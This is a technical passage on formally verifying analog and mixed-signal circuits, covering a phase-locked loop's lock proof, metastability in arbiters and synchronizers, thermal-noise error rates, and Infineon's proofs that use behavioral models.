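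The model is a *hybrid automaton*, a set of modes, each with its own differential equations, together with rules for switching between them. At the start of a cycle, both halves of the charge pump are off. If the reference finishes its cycle first, the half that pushes current in switches on. When the divider's output finishes its cycle, the other half switches on too. Both stay on for 50 picoseconds, the delay in switching them off, and then the automaton returns to its first mode. If the divider's output finishes first, the two halves switch on in the opposite order.

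The equations in each mode are linear and easy to handle, but the switches between modes are hard. Different states in the set switch at different times, so a standard tool has to compute where the set meets each switching condition and enclose the result in a new shape. Each enclosure adds error, and this loop switches thousands of times before it locks. Two existing tools the team tried, PHAVer and SpaceEx, failed because the loop converges so slowly near lock.

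### Replacing the switches with uncertain numbers

Their solution, *continuization*, replaces the switching with a linear rule that contains uncertain numbers. The 25 pF capacitor is one example. The pump stays on while the divider's output lags behind the reference, so a lag of φ cycles keeps it on for a time φ/r, where r is the frequency of the divider's output. Althoff and colleagues set limits on the control voltages in advance and check throughout the computation that the voltages stay within them. Within those limits, r is between 26.83 and 27.37 MHz.

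The pump current for this capacitor is between 9.9 and 10.1 µA. In one reference cycle, the capacitor's voltage therefore rises by k·φ, where k is between 14.5 and 15.1 mV. A lag of a tenth of a cycle raises it by about 1.5 mV. If the oscillator is early, φ is negative and the same formula gives the fall in voltage. The program no longer has to track when the pump switched or which half came on first.

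In the rule above, the error is proportional to φ, so it decreases as the loop approaches lock and the set can keep shrinking. A cruder method would treat the pump as possibly on or off for the whole interval in which it might switch, which would add the same error to every state in the set. Like the rewritten formula for the capacitor, the rule is more precise because it accounts for how two quantities depend on each other.

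The team represented the set with *zonotopes*, shapes built by adding line segments together. One segment gives a line, two give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon. A linear rule turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so the program only has to transform the center and each segment. The team also replaced the two phases with their difference, which left four variables.

### Reaching lock and staying there

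The proof has two parts. The first shows that, from every starting state, the phase difference falls to within 0.1 degrees, or about 10 picoseconds at 27 MHz. The program computes one set per reference cycle until the whole set is within that limit.

The second part shows that the loop then stays locked forever, which no finite simulation can show. The program computes another 100 cycles and draws a box around the resulting set of states. Then it continues from the full box, checking in every cycle that the phase difference remains within 0.1 degrees, until the whole set is back inside the box. Any state in the box must therefore return to it without losing lock, and the same argument applies after each return.

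The team divided the possible starting phases into five ranges. They only had to compute the cases in which the reference leads, because a symmetry argument covered the rest.

| Initial lag (cycles) | Proved limit on cycles to reach the box | Slowest of 30 simulations | Cycles computed for the whole proof | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1,845 | 1,271 | 2,039 | 55.0 s |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1,787 | 1,225 | 1,981 | 54.4 s |
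| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1,714 | 1,173 | 1,908 | 53.5 s |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1,616 | 1,086 | 1,811 | 47.8 s |
| 0 to 0.1 | 1,457 | 994 | 1,652 | 42.9 s |

The proved limits are 45 to 49 percent above the slowest simulations. Some of that gap must come from over-approximation, and some may come from slow cases that 30 random runs missed. The figures don't show how much each contributes. A designer who needs a guaranteed lock time would have to use the proved limit, which is about 68 microseconds in the worst range.

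The proof took about 27 milliseconds per reference cycle, little more than the 24 that one simulation of the same model took in MATLAB. A faster simulator, on a faster computer, needed only 2 milliseconds per cycle. In the 254 seconds that the proof took for all five ranges, that simulator could have run about 60 simulations of 2,000 cycles each, but engineers who want to cover random variation usually run thousands.

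### What the loop's proof assumes

Althoff and colleagues describe the result as covering all possible initial states, but an initialization circuit keeps those states close together. It sets the filter voltages to within 10 mV of chosen values whenever the chip powers up or the division ratio changes. Given the published oscillator constants, the initial frequency is then within 2.25 MHz of 27 GHz, an error of less than 0.01 percent, though the starting phase can be anything. This little extra hardware makes the proof much easier, as did the start-up circuit that Zhang and colleagues added to their ring oscillator.

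The parameter ranges are also narrow. The pump currents vary by ±1 percent, while each resistor, each capacitor and the oscillator's response to voltage has a fixed value. The method allows other parameters to be uncertain, but wider ranges would enlarge the sets. The published results don't show how wide the ranges could be before the proof fails.

The most obvious difference between the model and the chip is that the model ignores saturation. Its pump delivers full current at any voltage, so some filter voltages in the computed sets reach 10 V, although a chip made in this 32-nanometer process runs at roughly 1 V. If the pump pushes 500 µA through the loop's 50 kΩ resistor for half of each cycle, the average voltage across the resistor is 12.5 V. A real pump would deliver less current as its output approached the supply voltage, and the loop would probably take longer to correct its phase.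 The limit of 1,845 cycles therefore applies only to the model. The team left saturation and the oscillator's nonlinear response to its control voltage for future work.

Of the three failures, the proof rules out dithering by more than 0.1 degrees. It also rules out settling at the wrong frequency, since two signals that differ in frequency can't stay within 0.1 degrees of each other. It can't rule out an oscillator that fails to start, because the model's oscillator runs at 26.93 GHz even with no control voltage.

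The model may also not cover everything the transistors can do. Althoff and colleagues would choose its uncertain parameters by comparing it with a detailed circuit, but they acknowledge that the available comparison methods were only partly formal and couldn't guarantee complete coverage. They also omitted several proofs for lack of space, including the one for the symmetry argument. A reader has to take more on trust than with a digital equivalence proof that a small program can check.

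Deng (2012), in *SAT-based Verification for Analog and Mixed-signal Circuits*, checked another phase-locked loop with a more realistic oscillator, which has a curved response and stops below 0.29 V. Deng divided the state space into small boxes. For each box, ordinary simulation from many sample points found most of the boxes that the loop could enter next, and a solver then searched for any that the samples had missed. The simulations eliminated most of the solver's work, and the solver's search made the result complete. The fastest run took 1,013.7 seconds and used about 481 million short simulations and 6,516 solver calls.

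This run covered 2,000 ns, or 20 reference cycles, from a single small range of starting states. The loop counted as locked if the phase error was below 5 percent of a cycle, or 18 degrees, which is 180 times the error that Althoff and colleagues allowed. Unlike theirs, Deng's analysis included a nonlinear oscillator, but it was less precise, covered a smaller range of starting states and did not prove that the loop stays locked forever.

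### The cost of more nodes

A method that divides a circuit's possible states into boxes can handle four variables. If it splits each voltage range into 10 intervals, a circuit with 4 nodes has 10^4 boxes, and one with 20 nodes has 10^20. Visiting 10^20 boxes at a million per second would take about 3 million years. Lee, Althoff and colleagues note in *Automated Generation of Hybrid System Models for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Analog Circuits* (2015) that this growth often limits such methods to four continuous variables.

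Zonotopes avoid the grid, but they work best with linear equations, and transistors and diodes are nonlinear. Lee and colleagues replaced each diode's curve with four straight sections and each transistor's surface with 12 flat triangles. The circuit then follows linear equations as long as every device stays on the same section or triangle. But the number of combinations of sections and triangles also grows exponentially with the number of devices. A chain of ten stages, each with a resistor, an inductor, a capacitor and a diode, has 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations.

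Most of those combinations never occur, so the program works out the equations for one only when the reachable set gets to it. The ten-stage chain needed only 14. Computing the reachable set took less than 144 seconds, and generating the equations took about 2 more. Generating every combination in advance for just nine stages took 63,456 seconds, more than 17 hours, and 6 gigabytes of storage. The ten-stage chain has 20 variables, counting each capacitor voltage and inductor current as one, so the method does avoid the limits of a grid.

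The saving depends on how far the set spreads, because a wider set would cross into more combinations. In the two-stage version, the starting range for each capacitor voltage was only 0.01 V wide. The method also adds no margin for the difference between the straight sections and the real device curves, so the computed set encloses only the simplified circuit's behavior.

*Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2018) describes a different approach, based on ordinary simulation. With one input signal fixed, the method simulates the circuit from the center of its starting set and calculates how far any neighboring run can diverge from that simulation. Two runs that start a distance d apart are never more than d·e^(γt) apart after time t. The program derives γ from the circuit's equations and updates it along the run. For the resistor and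 capacitor above, with R at exactly 1 kΩ, γ is −1 per nanosecond. Two runs that start 100 mV apart are 13.5 mV apart after 2 ns, so one simulation with a shrinking margin around it covers every run from the starting set.

If the widened simulation avoids the forbidden states, the proof is complete. If the simulation itself enters them, the program has found a real fault. Otherwise it divides the starting set into smaller pieces and tries again.

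On a laptop, proving that the output never exceeds 1.32 V took 9 to 21 seconds for an inverter, about 1,000 seconds for a NOR gate, and 2,075 to 2,294 seconds for an OR gate, which is a NOR gate followed by an inverter and has six transistors. The circuits are tiny, but their equations contain hundreds of logarithms and exponentials. Competing tools did worse, and one of them, Flow*, couldn't verify any of the four models the team managed to transfer to it.

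Each of these proofs holds for a single input waveform, and Fan and colleagues list infinite sets of inputs as future work. Their margin can also grow too large to be useful to a designer. When they connected the OR gate's output back to one of its inputs and held the circuit near the balance between 0 and 1, the calculated range was still correct but grew to several thousand volts.

Some researchers analyze larger circuits in pieces. Lin and Li (2014), in *Parallel hierarchical reachability analysis for analog verification*, divide a circuit into subsystems with simpler behavior and solve them in parallel, using a simulation-assisted search like Deng's. But connected blocks influence one another, so analyzing one block for every voltage its neighbor might produce includes combinations that never occur, and the over-approximation grows.

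A related step, which comes before any proof, is to generate formal models automatically from transistor circuits. *From transistor level to cyber physical/hybrid systems* (2020) gives the limit of its existing method as 80 transistors, because of the same explosion in the number of states. For larger systems, it proposes modeling the blocks separately and combining the models, and it illustrates this with an example from autonomous driving. Kim and Kim (2023), in *Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Analog/Mixed-Signal Circuits With Trajectory-Based Reachable Sets*, present a newer algorithm that they call efficient and scalable, but as of 2026, 80 transistors still appears to be the largest size stated for any of these methods on a circuit treated as a single piece.

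A complete phase-locked loop is larger than this. A divider that counts to 1,000 needs at least ten flip-flops (the storage elements of digital logic), and a common flip-flop has about 20 transistors, so the divider alone would have about 200. A proof for the whole loop therefore has to use behavioral models for at least some of its parts.

### A stated confidence instead of a proof

Statistical model checking avoids the explosion by giving up certainty. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes a method that simulates the circuit with random draws, as in Monte Carlo simulation, and checks each run against the requirement until a statistical test can decide whether the circuit meets it often enough. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many nodes the circuit has, though each run takes longer for a larger circuit.

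Suppose a team wants to accept a circuit that succeeds in at least 99.9 percent of runs and reject one that succeeds in 99 percent or fewer. Between the two, either answer will do. The team also chooses how often it is willing to be wrong, say 1 percent of the time in each direction. The usual test, from the statistician Abraham Wald, keeps one number, the probability of the results so far for a 99 percent circuit divided by their probability for a 99.9 percent circuit. Each success multiplies this number by 0.990/0.999, and each failure multiplies it by 10. The team accepts the circuit when the number falls to about 0.01 and rejects it when the number reaches 99. (Legay and Delahaye print these two outcomes the wrong way round.)

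If every run succeeds, the test accepts the circuit after 508 runs. One failure adds about 254 more. Rarer faults require far more runs. Distinguishing one failure in a million runs from one in ten million with the same confidence would take about 5 million successful runs.

Legay and Delahaye describe a statistical method applied to a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that converts an analog signal into a rapid stream of bits. The circuit's internal voltages can saturate, or reach their limits, which usually spoils the conversion. Earlier researchers had used reachability analysis to check that the voltages stay within limits for every input signal in a given range. Their analysis took hours for signals of up to 31 sampling points. The statistical method handled signals of 24,000 points in seconds.

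The two times aren't directly comparable, because the reachability result covers every signal in the range, while the statistical result covers signals drawn at random. The statistical method also compared the frequencies in the analog input with those in the digital output for each run, and showed that saturation doesn't always ruin the conversion. Reachability analysis can't make this comparison, because it computes sets of states at each moment and doesn't keep individual signals.

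Statistical model checking needs a probability distribution for every uncertain quantity, so somebody has to decide how likely each input signal and device parameter is. The stated confidence holds only for those probabilities. For the integrator of Walter and colleagues, the test would report the same confidence even if it drew the slopes in a way that could not expose the fault. The basic form of statistical model checking also needs requirements that a finite run can settle. It could estimate how often a phase-locked loop locks within 1,845 cycles, but not whether the loop stays locked forever.

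## Arbiters and synchronizers: metastability and noise

With a phase-locked loop, a stated probability substitutes for a proof that would take too long, but with arbiters and synchronizers it is the most anyone can offer, because no physical circuit can meet the obvious specification.

An *arbiter* decides which of two signals came first. For example, two processors that share a memory can each send a request to an arbiter, which grants one at a time. A *synchronizer* samples a signal from a part of the system that runs on a different clock and outputs it as a 0 or 1 in step with the local clock. Large chips have many clocks, so they need many synchronizers.

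Both circuits store their result in a pair of inverters connected in a loop, like the bridge inverters in the Rambus oscillator. The pair has two stable states and, between them, a balance point where both nodes have the same intermediate voltage. If two requests reach the arbiter almost together, or the synchronizer's input is changing at the clock edge, the pair can start very close to that point. It may then stay between its stable states, a condition called *metastability*, for a time that has no upper limit.

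An oscilloscope can show metastability. In the traces described in Portland State University's *ShanghaiTech MRIS 3 Arbitration notes* (2023), a flip-flop's output starts high, falls to an intermediate level and stays there for a varying time. Then it usually goes back up, and less often goes down. The experimenters set the timing with a line of adjustable length. Changing the length by 1 mm, which alters the delay by only a few picoseconds, changed the traces greatly.

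Chaney and Molnar published early observations of this kind in *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* (1973). They reported that metastability had already caused significant system failures and that designers and users generally didn't appreciate the problem.

### Why no circuit can always decide in time

Suppose request A arrives x picoseconds before request B, with x negative if B is first. Let V(x) be the voltage on A's grant line 1 nanosecond after the later request. If A is far ahead, V(x) should be 1 V, and if B is far ahead, it should be 0 V. If the circuit's voltages depend continuously on the arrival times, V(x) changes gradually as x moves from one extreme to the other, so it must pass through 0.5 V. For some arrival times, then, the circuit still has no valid answer after 1 nanosecond. Waiting longer doesn't remove the problem, because the same argument works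 for any fixed time.

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 2012) extends this argument to every yes-or-no decision that depends on a continuously varying input. The name comes from the old puzzle of a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay. Lamport assumes only that a system's later state depends continuously on its starting state. The argument doesn't depend on how the circuit makes its decision, so adding circuitry can't get around it. People often suggest adding a detector that forces an answer when the circuit is undecided, but this has the same problem because deciding whether the circuit is undecided also depends on a continuous input.

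Engineers were slow to accept this. In his notes on *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport recalls that computer designers understood the problem in the 1950s, forgot it, and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. Many thought continuity didn't apply to a flip-flop because its stable states are discrete.

Marino gave a general proof in 1981 that metastability is unavoidable in systems with two stable states. As Mendler and Stroup summarize it in *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct*, the proof needs two inputs that drive the system to different stable states, and a connected set of possible inputs, so that one can change gradually into the other. It also assumes that the system can't anticipate later inputs and that its present state determines its future behavior. Some critics objected that Marino's inputs included waveforms too irregular to occur in practice. According to Branicky (1993),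 in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, these critics went on to prove that metastability is unavoidable even with more practical waveforms.

Branicky objected that many published arguments assume the circuit behaves continuously, which is what needs proof. His exact specification requires the arbiter to give one of its two answers within a time T_d of the first request. If the requests are at least T_a apart, the answer must be the right one, and if they are closer together, either will do. He assumed that the arbiter is finite, responds identically every time and has finite gain. Under these assumptions, two runs with almost equal arrival times can diverge only at a limited rate, so they can't have opposite answers by a fixed deadline. No choice of T_a and T_d lets such an arbiter meet the specification, even if a third answer meaning "I don't know" is allowed.

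Branicky notes that some reasonable models that mix discrete and continuous variables, as the model of the phase-locked loop did, can implement a perfectly reliable arbiter. A sound proof about such a model could therefore certify a circuit that nobody can build.

### Unlimited time does not make an arbiter perfect

Mendler and Stroup tested whether an arbiter could be perfect if it could take as long as it needed. They set five requirements. Requests may arrive at any time, independently of each other. If one or more requests persist, the arbiter eventually grants one of them. A grant lasts as long as its request. The grant ends soon after the request ends. The arbiter never grants two requests at once.

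They proved that no device with continuous behavior meets all five. They considered every possible pair of arrival times for two requests that never end. If A's grant line clearly reaches a high voltage at some moment for one pair, a small enough change in the arrival times leaves it high at that moment. The pairs for which A gets a grant therefore form an open region, one without its boundary, and so do the pairs for which B gets a grant. Since one request always succeeds, the two regions together cover all possible pairs. But the set of all pairs is a single connected piece, which two open regions can't cover without overlapping. In the overlap both processors get a grant, and because grants last, both eventually hold one at the same time.

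The proof shows only that the requirements conflict, so a designer can choose which one to weaken, and a real arbiter need not ever let both processors in. Connecting each request directly to its own grant line violates only the ban on simultaneous grants, while tying both grant lines permanently low violates only the requirement to eventually grant a request. Practical designs are much closer to the second extreme. In the common arbiter designed by Charles Seitz, a filter keeps both grant lines low until the voltages of the inverter pair are far enough apart. Both processors wait while the arbiter is undecided, which is usually much safer than letting both write to the memory.

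Branicky questions whether Mendler and Stroup's result matters in practice, since real devices always contain some noise. Mendler and Stroup accept that engineers can build arbiters with failure rates below any positive limit.

### How often a synchronizer fails

Branicky also calculated how long a decision has to take. His idealized arbiter has one variable, x, which starts at zero. While only one request is present, x moves at a constant rate in that request's direction. Once both are present, x grows at a rate proportional to its size. If one request leads by ε, the time x needs to reach a valid answer grows as ln(1/ε), and Branicky proved that under his assumptions no arbiter can improve on this growth rate.

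A real inverter pair behaves similarly near its balance point. The voltage difference between its nodes grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in each fixed interval τ. If τ is 20 picoseconds, starting ten times closer to balance adds only 46 picoseconds to the decision, so allowing a little extra time makes an unresolved output much less likely.

For a synchronizer, the same growth leads to a failure rate. Let T_w be the width of the window around the clock edge in which a change in the data would cause trouble if the circuit had no time to settle. After a settling time t, only changes in a much narrower window, T_w·e^(−t/τ), still leave it undecided. If the two clocks are unrelated, the chance that a given change falls in this window is the width of the window times the clock frequency f_c. The data changes f_d times per second, so the mean time between failures is

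MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T_w · f_c · f_d).

With τ = T_w = 20 ps, a receiving clock of 1 GHz and data that changes 100 million times per second, the denominator is 2 million per second. This is how often the synchronizer would fail if it had no time to settle. The table keeps T_w at 20 ps and varies τ and the settling time.

| Settling time t | Time constant τ | MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ns | 20 ps | About 10 hours |
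| 1 ns | 20 ps | About 80 million years |
| 0.5 ns | 30 ps | About 9 seconds |
| 1 ns | 30 ps | About 5 years |

An extra half nanosecond turns an unusable circuit into one that will probably never fail in its owner's lifetime. Designers get the extra time by passing the signal through several flip-flops in a row, a method that the Max Planck Institute for Informatics teaches in its chip-design course. Each flip-flop adds about one clock cycle of delay. Even if each synchronizer fails only once in 80 million years on average, when a company sells a million chips with 100 synchronizers each, one of them will fail about every ten months.

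The bottom two rows show how much depends on τ, which varies with the manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature. Dunham's thesis on synchronizer design derives an equation that links τ to the gain and bandwidth of the inverters, and uses AC analysis to optimize them. Linear analysis works well here because the circuit spends the critical time near a known operating point. But an MTBF calculated for a typical chip is a poor guide to the MTBF of a slow one, so a designer needs the largest τ that can occur under the permitted conditions.

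### Failures too rare to simulate

Ordinary simulation is poorly suited to finding such failures. O'Reilly explains in *Metastability Measurements* that for a failure probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, the starting voltages of the two nodes must differ by no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ of the supply voltage. With a 1 V supply, that is a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ V between two voltages of about 0.5 V. Standard double-precision numbers in that range are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so rounding errors can easily affect which state the simulated circuit settles into. Chaney and Rosenberger had already warned in *Characterization and Scaling of MOS Flip Flop Performance in Synchronizer Applications* (1979) that such a simulation might test the simulator's numerical methods more than the circuit.

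Random sampling doesn't solve this either. The statistical test from the phase-locked-loop example would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ successful runs to distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻¹⁶. At a thousand runs per second, that would take more than 150,000 years. Engineers therefore determine τ and T_w by measuring or simulating less extreme cases, then extrapolate with the formula.

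This extrapolation assumes that the inverter pair behaves linearly near balance, and it leaves out the larger voltage swings that bring the pair there. Some newer numerical methods include those swings. Including them matters because an underestimated failure rate leads to an unreliable chip, while an overestimated one leads the designer to add unnecessary delay.

For many designs, uncertainty about the device probably matters more than the choice of simulation method. *A digital metastability model for VLSI circuits* (Polzer, 2013) compared failure rates from a digital model and an analog simulation for a circuit of two latches. The rates differed much less between the two methods than they did with changes in temperature, voltage and process. Using the right τ would therefore matter more than calculating precisely.

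### Thermal noise and wrong decisions

A second kind of uncertainty comes from noise. An analog-to-digital converter often begins by connecting its input to a capacitor through a switch. Heat makes the electrons in the switch move at random, so the capacitor's voltage fluctuates slightly. When the switch opens, the capacitor keeps whatever voltage it had at that instant, including the error. The standard deviation of the error is

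σ = √(kT/C),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance. For 1 pF at a room temperature of 300 K, σ is about 64 µV. The resistance of the switch cancels out, so a better switch doesn't reduce this noise. A larger capacitor does, but halving the noise takes four times the capacitance, which costs area and power.

Suppose a comparator then has to decide whether the sampled voltage is above a threshold. If the true signal is six standard deviations above it, or about 386 µV, noise causes about one wrong answer in 10⁹ decisions. A comparator that makes a billion decisions a second would therefore be wrong about once a second. With a margin of ten standard deviations, about 640 µV, it would be wrong on average roughly once every 4 million years. No margin makes the probability zero, because the normal distribution that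 describes thermal noise is unbounded.

These figures are as sensitive to conditions as those for the synchronizer. If the chip heats up to 125 °C, σ rises to about 74 µV, so the 386 µV margin is only 5.2 standard deviations and the comparator makes nearly a hundred errors a second instead of one. A specification that gives an error rate is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the signal margin and temperature.

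Noise prevents a metastable circuit from staying balanced forever, but it hardly changes the MTBF. Lamport compares the circuit to a ball on a knife edge. Vibration makes it practically impossible to balance the ball on purpose, but if the ball lands in a random position, vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to push it off. Similarly, a synchronizer's starting voltages are spread over a range far wider than the noise, so a random shift of some tens of microvolts moves about as many cases toward balance as away from it.

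### What can be proved about an arbiter

Verification can still establish a lot if the claim allows for metastability. Mitchell (1996), in *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely*, showed that a simplified arbiter eventually grants a pending request with probability one and meets all the other requirements of an ideal arbiter. Like the argument for the ring oscillator's start-up, the proof relies on the fact that the states that stay trapped near balance have zero volume.

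Unlike earlier results, Mitchell's proof allows the requests to change, within stated conditions, while the arbiter is still metastable. But the proof is for the simplified arbiter, which he chose because its equations were manageable. He then drew parallels between it and Seitz's arbiter, which engineers use in practice. As with the oscillator, the proof sets no limit on the wait, so designers of a processor that needs an answer within 1 nanosecond also need to know how often the arbiter will take longer.

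Yan and Greenstreet (2008), in *Verifying an Arbiter Circuit*, applied reachability analysis to the circuit's nonlinear equations. They proved that their arbiter never grants both requests at once, follows the request-and-grant protocol and issues grants fairly. They also proved a limit on its response time, but only for uncontested requests. The impossibility argument doesn't rule out such a limit, because an uncontested request doesn't require a close decision.

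Their proof covers infinite families of input waveforms, whereas the method of Fan and colleagues handled one waveform at a time. Each family consists of all the waveforms that stay inside a Brockett annulus, a ring-shaped region on a plot of voltage against rate of change. A signal goes once around the ring as it rises from low to high and returns to low.

A specification language must be able to express probability to state such results formally. Yan's University of British Columbia dissertation, *Projectagon-based reachability analysis for circuit-level formal verification*, extended a standard logic for statements about time to cover continuous time, voltages and probability.

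### Letting digital proofs assume that signals settle

Most digital designers assume, without analyzing the inverter pair, that it settles in time, and prove that the rest of the system works whichever value it settles to. *Formal verification of a time-triggered hardware interface* (Schmaltz, 2011) does this for a receiver that follows FlexRay, a communication standard for cars. In its model, a register that samples a changing signal briefly has an undefined value, then arbitrarily becomes 0 or 1, so the proof has to work for both.

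FlexRay tolerates a wrong choice because the sender holds every bit for eight clock cycles. The receiver counts the eight copies and keeps one from near the middle, where the signal is stable. A falling edge at the start of each byte resets the counter, which corrects for small differences between the sender's and receiver's clocks. Schmaltz proved that the receiver always reads at least seven of the eight copies correctly, and that a complete message arrives intact.

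The proof also showed that the count at which the receiver keeps a bit must be one to three higher than the value to which the counter resets. The standard's values of 5 and 2 satisfy this constraint, but an early version of the hardware had a value that didn't. Separating the analog and digital questions helped expose this digital mistake. The theorem applies only as long as every register settles in time, and the MTBF formula estimates how often one doesn't.

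Such assumptions need care because verification tools often take their components from a library that describes each one by axioms. Mendler and Stroup give a small state machine that satisfies all five of their requirements, so the requirements are consistent in a model with discrete values and discrete time. If a library combines the same requirements with continuous signals, its axioms contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could then certify a faulty chip through valid reasoning. Schmaltz's arbitrary choice between 0 and 1 avoids this contradiction because it is a discontinuous step.

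Another approach lets some signals stay metastable and limits their effect. Friedrichs, Lenzen and Függer (2016), in *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, accept that no digital circuit can avoid, resolve or detect metastability with certainty. They contain it by *logical masking*. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the voltage on its other input, and an OR gate with one input at 1 likewise outputs 1.

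A selector that outputs a when s is 1 and b when s is 0 can compute s·a + (not s)·b. If a and b are both 1, the output should be 1 whatever s is. But if s is metastable, both products can be at intermediate voltages, and the output may be invalid. Adding a third product, a·b, solves this because it is 1 regardless of s and so holds the output at 1.

The selectors with and without the third product give the same output for every combination of zeros and ones. A program that minimizes the number of gates would remove a·b as redundant, and an equivalence check would accept the smaller circuit. The proof would be correct, but the circuit would have lost its protection against metastability. A check that tests only Boolean equivalence can't detect this loss, whether a person or a machine designed the circuit. To detect it, the check would also have to represent the intermediate voltage as a third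 value.

### A specification these circuits can meet

A specification for an arbiter should separate guarantees that must always hold from those that can hold only with some probability. For a stated circuit model and family of input waveforms, it can require that the arbiter never grant two requests at once and that it always respond to an uncontested request within a set time. For contested requests, it should give the probability that the arbiter is still undecided after a stated time. If the resolution time constant τ is 20 ps and two requests arrive at random within the same 20 ps window, the probability that the arbiter is still undecided after 1 ns is about 2 × 10⁻²².

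A synchronizer's specification needs a mean time between failures, the settling time, both frequencies and the worst permitted τ. A comparator's needs an error rate at a given signal margin and temperature. If a machine generates one of these circuits, an output gate can require a proof of the absolute requirements and an independent calculation of the rates. It can't accept the machine's own value for τ, because changing τ from 30 to 20 picoseconds would make a circuit that fails every 9 seconds appear to fail only every 10 hours.

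## A mixed-signal block proved with a model of its analog part

Schmaltz's FlexRay proof replaced a register's analog behavior with an arbitrary choice between 0 and 1. Chip companies do something similar with whole analog blocks. They write a behavioral model that a digital tool can read, substitute it for the transistors, and prove that the digital logic works with it.

Mohanty and Gadde (2024), in *Analogous Alignments*, describe such a project at the German chip maker Infineon. The block is a write-once, read-many memory for automotive chips. The memory is analog, and the rest of the chip reaches it through a digital serial interface with a bank of registers. This version was a test chip, made to find out whether the analog circuitry could take up less area. Mohanty and Gadde say engineers often check test chips loosely and then get silicon that doesn't work.

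### What the formal tool could read

Infineon already had a behavioral model of the memory, written for simulation. The model receives a start signal, an operation and a delay setting. It blocks further transactions, waits for the chosen delay, stores or returns the data, and sends an acknowledgment. Mohanty and Gadde first used Jasper, a formal tool from Cadence, assuming that the analog part behaves ideally. Then they rewrote the model so that Jasper could include it in the proof.

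Formal tools of this kind accept only discrete values, so a software package converted the model's analog signals to digital ones. Jasper could then read the model, but it couldn't check whether any analog value was right. Chains of flip-flops replaced the delays, approximating their length in clock cycles. Ordinary logic replaced the commands that only a simulator can execute. Mohanty and Gadde left it to future work to prove that the rewritten model is equivalent to the original.

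The fixed delay could hide a fault. Suppose the real acknowledgment arrives between 95 and 130 ns after the request, and the clock period is 10 ns. The logic then sees it after 10 to 13 cycles. A model with 11 flip-flops always delivers it after 11, so the proof would miss a fault that appears only at 13. The model could instead leave the delay open within that range, as Schmaltz did with the register's value, so the tool would have to check every case.

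A program generated the properties from a structured description of the registers, including their access rules and reset values. The properties covered reading and writing the registers, chaining several devices on the same interface, and exchanging signals between the interface and the memory. Ready-made checks in Jasper also covered the registers and the wiring between the analog and digital parts.

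One property, that data read back equals the data written, was hard to prove. A 16-bit word takes 32 clock cycles to transfer, and another transaction has to come between the write and the read. Jasper had to cover both reads and writes for that transaction, which greatly increased the number of states. Mohanty and Gadde used *k-induction*, which first proves that a property holds for the first k cycles after reset, then that whenever it has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one. The second step can fail because of states that the circuit never reaches. Jasper suggested a helper property that kept the register data stable, and the proof then finished quickly.

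The checks found four kinds of fault. Some connections had different widths at their two ends. A register did not reset at the start of a new transaction, so the data came out wrong. Some fields that should have been read-only were writable. An interrupted transfer corrupted the next one as well, because the interface had no error handling. Mohanty and Gadde report that the development took one working week, but they give no run times, saying only that the tool proved the properties in "minimum time".

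### Any transistors would pass

All four faults were in the digital logic or the wiring, where this method can find them. The memory's transistor netlist was never an input to the proof, so Jasper would report the same result if someone replaced the netlist with a circuit that loses its data when hot. The proof therefore can't be used to screen machine-generated memory circuits, because any circuit would pass. The theorem covers the digital logic together with the model, so it applies to the actual block only if the transistors conform to that model.

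Another Infineon project used simulation to include the transistors. *Efficient Verification of a RADAR SoC Using Formal and Simulation-Based Methods* (Kumar, Litterick and Candido, 2024) describes the verification of a radar chip that senses human motion. The analog team supplied *real-number models* of the transmitter, the receiver and other analog blocks, which represent a voltage as a decimal number inside a digital simulator. The digital team ran its tests with these models and recorded the digital waveforms for selected use cases. The analog team then replayed the recordings in an analog simulator on the design with its transistor netlist. Formal proof covered digital parts such as buffers and bus logic. The team also wanted to prove that the analog multiplexers, which select one of several analog signals, were connected correctly, but the formal tool couldn't handle them, so the team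 simulated them.

The proof for the memory covers every permitted sequence of commands, but only for the model. Extending it to the transistor circuit requires showing that the model includes everything the circuit can do. Replaying the waveforms can't establish this, because it can expose departures from the model only in the recorded scenarios. *Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) defines a relation for this purpose, called *reachset conformance*. For the same starting states and inputs, every output that the real system can produce at a given moment must also be possible in the model. The model may allow other outputs too, but if it never produces a forbidden output, neither does the system.

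### Comparing two circuits state by state

A weaker check is whether the netlist and the model behave almost alike. Lars Hedrich's group at Goethe University Frankfurt developed a tool for this called Vera, based on the methods in Steinhorst and Hedrich's *Advanced methods for equivalence checking of analog circuits with strong nonlinearities* (2010). The netlist and the model usually have different variables. An amplifier's netlist may have dozens of node voltages while its model has two, so the tool first has to find a common description.

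It starts at an operating point, replaces each circuit with its linear approximation there and calculates the eigenvalues, as Greenstreet and Yang did for the ring oscillator. It sorts them, drops the ones that matter least and rewrites both circuits in new variables z, one for each remaining eigenvalue. The same z now describes a state of either circuit. The tool moves a small step in z, translates that step into each circuit's own voltages, and repeats the calculation at the new point. At every point it computes

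ε = ‖z′_A − z′_B‖,

where z′_A and z′_B are the rates at which circuits A and B move away from that state.

For example, a 1 kΩ resistor charges a 1 pF capacitor from a 1 V input, and a behavioral model of this circuit has a time constant 5 percent too long. When the capacitor is empty, its voltage rises at 1 V/ns in the circuit and 0.952 V/ns in the model, so ε is 0.048 V/ns. The difference is largest in this starting state and shrinks to zero as the capacitor charges.

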